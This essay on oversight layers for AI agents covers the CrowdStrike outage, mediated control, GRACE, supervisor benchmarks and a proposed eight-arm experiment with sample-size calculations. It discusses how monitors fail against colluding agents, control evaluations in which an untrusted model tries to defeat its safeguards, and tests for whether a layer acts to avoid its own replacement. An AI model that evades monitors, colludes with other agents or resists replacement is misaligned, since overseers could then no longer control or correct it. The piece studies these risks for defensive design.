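CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the rule affected about 8.5 million devices in that time. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.

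Withdrawing the rule protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, explain that repair required direct access to each machine, although CrowdStrike introduced automated techniques three days later. They scanned internet-facing services at 2,232 US hospitals and found disruptions at 759. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 related directly to patient care, including access to health records and fetal monitoring. External scans cannot establish the cause of every disruption, but one measure of failed connections to health-record systems rose from an average of 6 a day in the preceding two weeks to 128 on the day of the update.

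CrowdStrike had tested its rules less thoroughly than its code. It released new versions of Falcon, including its AI models, first to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could stay a version or two behind. It classed detection rules as configuration data, so it sent them to all customers at once. For the July rule, CrowdStrike relied on a stress test from March, the validation software and the success of four earlier rules of the same type.

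The company then changed several parts of the process:

- Falcon now supplies all 21 values and checks the length of the list before reading from it.
- Automated tests try a specific value in every field, and every new rule goes through testing of its own.
- New rules go to a small group of machines first, and CrowdStrike watches for problems before sending them further.
- Customers can take new rules early, take them later or decline them.

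Customers who wait are safer from a faulty rule but, as Meyers pointed out, go without the latest information about threats. Representative Eric Swalwell told the U.S. House of Representatives hearing that, after a faulty update in 2007, another security firm, Symantec, had already adopted gradual releases and a way to restore crashed systems automatically.

The incident shows that reading a rule is no substitute for running it. The July rule matched its written definition, so a careful reviewer could have approved it, and the fault appeared only when the actual program ran it. The incident does not show that a learning layer would have done better, since one that changed itself on every machine at once would carry the same risk.

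A gradual release would also be cheap for the refund desk. Suppose the shop tries each new rule on 5 percent of refunds for a day. The gap stays open for the other 95 percent, so the shop pays an average of 1.9 fraudulent refunds, or $152. But a rule that blocks every honest refund would cost $1,000 that day instead of $20,000. The trial saves money on average if more than about one new rule in 125 is that bad.

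### Mediated control

In *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, Rivelli (2025) proposes limiting AI to drafting, however capable it becomes. Under this approach, which he calls "mediated control", a language model designs deterministic programs or written procedures for staff to follow. Experts test the designs and, where they can, prove that critical parts are correct. People then decide whether to use the designs, ideally through elected bodies when the decision affects a whole society.

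His argument starts from checklists, which surgeons and pilots follow because people make mistakes when tired or stressed. Language models also give inconsistent and sometimes false answers, so putting them in direct control of critical systems would bring back the unreliability that checklists were meant to reduce. Using them as designers keeps their inventiveness and lets people examine a design before it affects anything.

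Removing chance from the verdicts doesn't make them predictable, however. Rivelli acknowledges that the only way to discover how some deterministic programs behave is to run them. He recommends choosing programs that people can verify, and monitoring them in use.

Making sure that people understand the code is a harder problem. Rivelli wants the model to write its code in separate modules and explain the reasons for each, and he suggests that experts ask the model about any design they still struggle to follow. Reviewers would then depend on the model that wrote the code to understand what they are approving. A model with a mistaken idea of fraud could write a bad rule and give a convincing explanation for it, without any intention to deceive.

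Rivelli also concedes that no framework can guarantee safety against a sufficiently advanced and deceptive AI, and that some systems may be too complex for deterministic rules. For those systems, he would consider hybrids in which learned components interpret inputs or adjust settings within fixed limits. The paper reports no tests, and he suggests that his framework may be best seen as a thought experiment. The framework should work best for short rules that a reviewer can fully understand, but people could often have written those rules themselves.

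### GRACE and a rule learned from a case

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues build revision into the governance layer in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. GRACE surrounds an existing agent with two components, a Moral Module and a Guard. The module determines which types of action are permissible, using written reasons and an order of priority among them. The agent chooses how to act within those limits, and the Guard blocks actions outside them. A Moral Advisor, who may be a person or a committee, comments on particular cases, and the module revises its rules in response.

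In one example, an AI therapy assistant has rules to protect private data and to follow the patient's stated wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The module classifies the patient's location as private, so the assistant tells nobody. The advisor responds that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The module then adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy.

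Suppose the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule conflicts with the rule about wishes, and nobody has ranked the two. GRACE treats both actions as permissible and lets the agent choose, so the hardest decision goes back to the system that the layer is supposed to contain. An operator could instead send unranked conflicts to a person, which is Koch's default for ambiguous or high-impact decisions.

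Because the reasons are written down, it is easy to see why GRACE permitted something and to challenge that decision. But Jahn and colleagues note that the quality of the rules depends on that of the advisor's feedback, and a rule drawn from one case may fit the next one badly. The Guard may also need neural components to interpret what it observes, and its checks would then not always be exact. Two early implementations exist, but the full version and its evaluation were still to come when the paper appeared.

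### Separating judgment from enforcement

A stricter design would prevent the judge from acting at all. Monitoring programs would collect evidence about a suspect agent, and a model such as Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI would decide whether the agent had crossed a defined limit. Separate programs with narrow powers would carry out the decision. The judge would have no long-term memory and would not initiate any process itself, so it would have few ways to entrench its position.

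The response would begin with observing the agent, then move to restricting it and cutting off its communications, both reversible. Permanent removal would come last, after time for an appeal. Starting with reversible steps makes sense because monitors will raise false alarms, and operators tend to switch off safeguards that make serious mistakes.

Separating the judge from the programs that enforce its decisions limits the judge's powers but does little about bad judgment. If those programs always obey, a judge that consistently favors one side has almost as much influence as one that enforces its own decisions. The judge also depends on the monitors to supply the right evidence. Where agents act on the physical world within seconds, there may be no time to reverse anything.

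The same separation is easier to apply to rule changes. A model that finds a gap in the rules and drafts a new one should not also have the password to install it.

### When the layer depends on an agent again

A gate can make every decision without a language model and still depend on the model that wrote its rules. The people who check the model's drafts determine how much it depends on that model. Suppose a model drafts 100 rules a year and five are bad. A reviewer who catches four of them lets one through, but a reviewer who approves everything lets all five through, and the model is then in effect installing its own rules after a delay.

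Review also does nothing about rules that the model never proposes. If the shop relies on a model to identify new kinds of fraud, it depends on the model from the first stage, before there is a draft to read.

A shop can use a model to draft rules without depending on an adaptive agent. A model that drafts one rule on request and retains nothing between requests has no continuing aim. Neither does AgentTrust's judge, although the layer around it writes new rules from its findings. But if the shop trains the drafting model to reduce refund losses over a quarter, it again has a goal-directed overseer, one that influences every future verdict. Such a model could propose a series of rules that are each reasonable but together make refunds almost impossible to get.

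Even so, reviewing each rule change is probably safer for the refund desk than letting an agent adapt at each verdict. A manager can examine ten rule changes a month much more carefully than 400 refunds a day. The shop can also rerun last month's refunds under a proposed rule and see which verdicts change. If it records the version of the rules behind each verdict, it can restore the previous version after a mistake and find every customer affected. The shop could do much of this with a fraud model that retrains every night, but nobody could read what had changed in the model.

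These advantages shrink when harm spreads faster than people can review a rule or when restoring the old rules doesn't undo the damage, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers. One compromise lets a model install stricter rules immediately but makes them expire after a day unless a person renews them. Progent already adopts changes automatically if they permit nothing new. At the refund desk, the worst such rule would block a day's honest refunds and cost about $20,000. In a hospital, patients could die if a rule blocked access to their records for a day, so a person would need to approve even a temporary restriction.

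## What evidence would decide the question

An experiment could test whether reviewed rule changes work better than a layer that adapts by itself, but nobody seems to have published one. The studies described so far compare written rules with no rules or with model judges. A few of the layers have some features of an agent. ReGuard, the guardrail trained to steer a simulated car, takes its own recovery steps but doesn't learn while it supervises, and AgentTrust learns but returns only verdicts. No published study appears to compare a fixed gate with a full adaptive agent.

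*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tests three guardrails that follow written rules, although its name suggests a test of agents that guard other agents. The guardrails allow an action, block it or send back a correction, such as a note that a required field is missing. The supervisor in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) has much wider powers. It can advise a working agent, correct what that agent observes and call in another agent to check a fact, but its purpose is to improve efficiency rather than safety.

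### The closest tests so far

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests supervision in a setting much like the refund desk. An AI agent works in the back office of a simulated online shop, where it issues refunds, cancels orders and adjusts stock. A supervising model sees every irreversible action before it happens and may replace one action per run with another. Nobody tells it whether the run is heading for failure. On the 62 of 87 runs that were heading for failure, the best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised the success rate by 45.5 percentage points. However, the study did not compare supervisors with written rules, and the agents were making honest mistakes rather than trying to get past the supervisor.

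Regulators with their own goals are easier to find in simulated economies. In *The AI Economist* (2021), a learning planner sets taxes to improve social welfare while simulated workers learn how to respond. The planner beat the baselines even though workers found ways to game the taxes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that this ranking depends on how welfare is measured and on workers having no responses beyond those modeled.

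*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) comes closer to the question. It simulates 80 firms that learn how close to a legal limit they can profitably operate under five kinds of regulator. One regulator learns by trial and error to reduce a combined penalty for consumer harm, audit costs, crowding near the limit and frequent rule changes. At each step, it can tighten or relax the limit, order more or fewer audits, or do nothing.

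| Regulator | Consumer harm (index) | Firms just inside the limit | Rule churn (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague fixed rules | 0.175 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Clear fixed rules | 0.202 | 41.1% | 0 |
| Clear rules with routine updates | 0.194 | 40.9% | 0.244 |
| Regulator that learns | 0.183 | 38.2% | 3.111 |
| Updates plus measures against gaming | 0.177 | 38.0% | 0.200 |

The learning regulator did better than clear fixed rules but changed the rules far more than any other regulator. Among the regulators with clear rules, the one with the lowest harm updated by a written procedure, varied its audits at random and intervened when a noisy signal showed actual harm. Removing that signal raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element raised it only to 0.179. So most of the advantage came from checking outcomes, which the learning regulator could not do.

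Xufeng He notes that the learning regulator may simply be undertrained, and all of these firms are invented. The limit of five moves is a bigger problem here, because a regulator that can only adjust a threshold and an audit rate can't do anything like hiding the complaints form. The simulation therefore can't test the main fear about goal-directed layers.

### Eight layers on the same tasks

A better experiment would vary three things separately: whether people write the layer's rules or it learns them, whether they stay fixed or update during use, and whether the layer can only return verdicts or can also take steps of its own. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arms, as researchers call the groups in an experiment. At the refund desk they might look like this:

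| Arm | Rules | During use | Powers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written | Fixed | Verdicts only | Limits at $100 and $500 |
| 2 | Written | Fixed | Own steps | The limits, plus a script that requests a photograph |
| 3 | Written | Updating | Verdicts only | A formula that lowers the limits after confirmed fraud |
| 4 | Written | Updating | Own steps | The formula and the script together |
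| 5 | Learned | Fixed | Verdicts only | A frozen fraud model |
| 6 | Learned | Fixed | Own steps | A frozen model that decides what to ask the customer |
| 7 | Learned | Updating | Verdicts only | A fraud model that retrains every night |
| 8 | Learned | Updating | Own steps | The adaptive agent |

Every arm should supervise the same AI systems and receive the same record. If the learned arms receive the customer's letter, the written arms need a field containing a language model's summary of it. Otherwise the learned arms might perform better only because they had more information.

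Researchers would estimate the effect of updating by comparing all four updating arms with all four fixed ones, and the other two effects in the same way, so each run helps answer all three questions. They could also see how the properties interact. For example, letting a layer take its own steps may help only if the layer also updates.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes software for comparisons of this kind, which can change the defense while holding the task, the attack and the agents constant. In one comparison, a model judge that saw only single actions and one that also used the history each cut the success rate of a compromised coding agent's attacks from 72 to 12 percent. Neither gave measurable protection against two colluding agents, because each agent's actions can look harmless when viewed alone.

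The eight arms still don't isolate the effect of having a goal. Whether a learned layer has a goal depends on its training, so researchers should train two versions of arm 8, rewarding one for handling each refund correctly and the other for keeping refund losses low over a quarter. If only the second version starts discouraging honest customers, its goal is the likely cause.

### Measuring the harm a layer causes

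The experiment should count misses, false blocks and completed tasks using a check that the layer can't see or alter. Canale and Soulis use a program that compares every refund with the correct amount, to the cent. Relying on the layer's own record would be risky. When Xufeng He made the simulated rules clearer, the share of firms that appeared to be just inside the limit rose by 12 percentage points, but the share that actually were rose by only 4.

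Harm caused by the layer is harder to measure because researchers have to know what would have happened without its intervention. Canale and Soulis restore the shop to its exact state before the intervention, then let the agent continue five times with the new action and five times with the agent's original action. The second set, which they call a paired placebo, is necessary because agents often recover unaided. When the researchers restarted failed runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7 percent succeeded.

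The method also detects interventions that make things worse. In one run, the agent issued a refund of €2.66, and a model reviewing the run afterward changed it to €12.26. None of the five continuations with the €12.26 refund succeeded, compared with three of five with the original.

False blocks vary a lot in how much they disrupt the work. One supervisor, GPT-6 Luna, interfered with 8 of the 25 runs that were going well, but the success rate didn't fall. Hagag and colleagues found that a monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28 percent of harmless tasks, but completion didn't measurably fall because agents could retry. Setting the monitor's threshold high enough to remove the false blocks raised the attack success rate from 12 to 30 percent. An experimenter who counted only false blocks might therefore choose the worse setting.

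A simulation can reveal instrumental goals only if it gives the layer opportunities to act on them. The researchers could announce an update that will replace the layer, and send it to the layer for approval. They could also give the arms that act on their own access to the complaints form, the customer accounts and the fraud statistics. They could then compare each arm's behavior before a planned replacement with its behavior in an ordinary week.

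A test like this needs its own safeguards. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes one supervisor to check an agent's permissions and another to assess the consequences of its actions. The second might detect that an agent is using a shared software service to pass messages to agents that should be working separately. The paper also proposes a rule that stops the test when it could affect real systems, without waiting for the supervisors to agree.

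### New tasks, trained opponents and stronger systems

Each arm should be tested on familiar tasks, on kinds of task its designers haven't seen, and against a governed system that has trained against that particular layer. Most studies omit the last condition. Hagag and colleagues used fixed attacks and acknowledge that this probably makes unchanging defenses look better than they are. To keep the comparison fair, the governed system should get the same number of training attempts against every arm.

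The updating arms also need a realistic delay between a fraud and the response to it. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models an institution that punishes misbehavior according to an out-of-date count. The share of agents that misbehave settles down only if the delay is shorter than

π / [2k × a × x(1 − x) × (1 − a/C)]

Here a is the gain from misbehaving, C is the punishment, x is the share misbehaving at the balance point, and k measures how sharply the institution reacts. With the invented values a = 0.5, C = 1, x = 0.3 and k = 10, the longest safe delay is about three units of time. Doubling k halves that limit. If the delay exceeds the limit, waves of misbehavior alternate with crackdowns.

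Itkin then simulated 240 agents and found that the results depended heavily on the kind of agent. Among agents that reacted only to the current level of alarm, misbehavior surged past a set threshold in 96 percent of runs once the delay reached eight steps. The figure was 66 percent even at 20 steps for agents that learned from past punishment, and zero for agents with fixed behavior. An updating layer that copes well with one kind of agent may therefore do badly with another, so the experiment should include several kinds.

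Researchers should also repeat the tests with stronger governed systems, because the trend matters more than any single score. If the fixed gate missed 1, 2 and 4 percent of harmful actions across three generations of the shop's AI model, while the adaptive agent missed 2 percent each time, results from the first generation alone would favor the gate, which would be the wrong choice by the third. Operators can also upgrade the governance layer, so a second series of tests should give the learned arms a newer model at each stage.

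As Hong and colleagues found with GPT-5, better systems fail less often, which makes differences between governance layers harder to measure. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which completed 92 percent of its tasks on the first attempt. In 210 attempts, they found only three tasks that it failed consistently, and it solved most of the reruns of those three.

### How many runs it would take

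If a layer fails with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when p ≈ 3/n, so after n runs without a failure, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

For a request that could cost the shop $500,000, the break-even chance of harm was about 1 in 10,000. To show that a layer fails less often than that, testers would need 30,000 runs without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 47,000.

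Comparing two layers takes fewer runs if failures are more common. To detect the difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, each arm needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 1 percent failure rate from a 0.5 percent rate takes about 4,700 runs per arm, or 37,600 runs for eight arms. Testing under three conditions raises the total to 112,800, and repeating the tests for three generations of governed system raises it to 338,400. At an invented price of 50 cents per run, this would cost about $170,000, which a large AI company can afford.

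Existing studies are far smaller. The 12 percent attack rate in Hagag and colleagues' coding test has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.6 to 23.8 percent. The test was large enough to show that the monitor helped, but not to show which of two good monitors is better.

Some harms also have to be measured per month rather than per refund. In the shop's first cost comparison, the adaptive agent was no longer worthwhile if its chance of a drastic act exceeded 0.64 percent a month. Ruling out a chance that high takes about 470 simulated months without such an act, and each month must include enough ordinary work for the agent to learn from.

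A layer that updates is also harder to test, because 30,000 successful runs are evidence only about the version tested. The operator could retest the layer after every update, or allow only updates that make it stricter. Researchers could also test the whole learning process by running many copies for six simulated months each, but each copy's six months would count as only one run.

### Why related runs count for less

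The 3/n rule assumes that the runs are independent. If researchers get their 30,000 runs by repeating 300 tasks 100 times each, many of the runs will turn out alike. A common correction divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the 30,000 runs are worth about 1,440 independent ones. They can then rule out a failure rate above roughly 1 in 480, which is a long way from 1 in 10,000.

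Xufeng He's simulation produced 2,880,000 records of what a firm did in one period, but only 30 separate runs for each regulator. The statistical tests rightly use the runs. The 45,000 actions in Yang's AgentTrust simulation should also count as fewer independent observations, because they came from replayed streams.

Recorded runs also make supervision easier by allowing hindsight. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it chose corrections after seeing each complete run and being told that it had failed, but by only 30.6 points when it watched the same 62 runs and intervened step by step. The three other models that Canale and Soulis tested both ways showed no clear difference, so the size of the problem is uncertain. It is still a good reason not to choose a governance layer by its accuracy on old logs.

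### Results that would favor each side

Before the experiment starts, the researchers should publish the weight they give each kind of harm and how much task completion they require. Otherwise, supporters of either design could choose weights that favor it after seeing the results.

| Result, at equal task completion | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Arm 1 has the lowest expected loss, and its lead holds against trained opponents and stronger systems | The fixed controller |
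| Arm 8 has the lowest expected loss under the same conditions, including the harm it causes itself | The adaptive agent |
| Arm 5 does as well as arms 7 and 8 | Model judges, without adaptation |
| Arm 2 or 4 does as well as arm 8 | Wider permissions, without agency |
| Arm 1 catches up with arm 8 when every arm gets a fuller record | Better information, without agency |
| Of the two versions of arm 8, the one rewarded for quarterly losses does more harm | Avoiding long-term goals, even in learned layers |

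Testing the row about information requires running at least part of the experiment twice, once with a shorter record and once with a fuller one. Suppose arm 1 misses 6 percent of frauds and arm 8 misses 2 percent when the record leaves out the delivery address. If adding the address brings arm 1 down to 2.2 percent, the shop can close nearly all of the gap by adding that field, without using an agent.

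I expect the adaptive agent to do better on new tasks and against trained opponents, but occasionally to do something drastic. The answer would then depend on how much harm its worst action could cause. An operator that can cap the loss at a few hundred dollars might reasonably choose the agent, while a hospital or a bank might not.

If the experiment detects no difference between the eight arms, the operator can still choose by cost and legibility, which both favor written rules for a simple task.

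### What incident reports can add

Incident reports show failures that the designers of an experiment wouldn't think to include. For example, a simulation of governance layers would probably not have included the mismatch between rule and program that caused the CrowdStrike outage. Researchers can turn each report into a new test for all eight arms.

Incident reports are much less useful for comparing designs, because they seldom give the number of layers in use or the number of actions those layers checked. Suppose a public database lists 12 serious incidents with fixed gates and three with adaptive agents. If 20,000 companies use fixed gates and 1,000 use adaptive agents, the rates are 6 and 30 incidents per 10,000 companies, so fixed gates have the lower rate despite having four times as many incidents.

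Even with a good denominator, the estimated rate of a rare event is very uncertain. CrowdStrike released about 4,000 rule updates a year. If one update in a year caused a disaster, the observed rate would be 1 in 4,000, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 700.

Reporting is also uneven because wrong blocks are easier to notice than small frauds, and a company may have no reason to report a harmful action that its layer stopped. A useful report would state what kind of layer was running, which version of the rules it used, how many actions it had checked and whether the harmful action passed through it. The last detail would help distinguish a wrong verdict from a boundary that nobody had switched on, as in the Gemini test with the faulty network setting.

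### Standards and safety cases

The best-known standard for equipment that prevents accidents is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. For a protective function that has to act only occasionally, its strictest level requires an average chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 each time the function is needed. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 successful runs. For software, the standard relies mainly on requirements for how engineers develop and check the software, which suits a short list of written rules much better than a trained model.

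A safety case, which is a more flexible approach, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers have also proposed safety cases for advanced AI. Some of the evidence can come from control evaluations, in which an untrusted model tries to defeat the safeguards around it. Hagag and colleagues describe their own tests as a partial control evaluation because their attacks didn't adapt.

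For the refund desk's fixed gate, the safety case would have to support five claims:

1. Every refund passes through the gate.
2. The gate applies its rules correctly.
3. The record is accurate enough for those rules.
4. Losses through permitted refunds stay below a stated amount.
5. The gate's own failures, such as an outage, do limited damage.

An engineer can test the first claim by trying to issue a refund some other way, and proof or inspection can establish the second. The third and fourth need data from real use. A safety case for the adaptive agent needs the same five claims, but the second becomes a claim about the agent's judgment, and the fifth has to cover anything its permissions allow. The evidence for both would come from experiments like the one above, and the operator would have to show that both claims still hold after each update.
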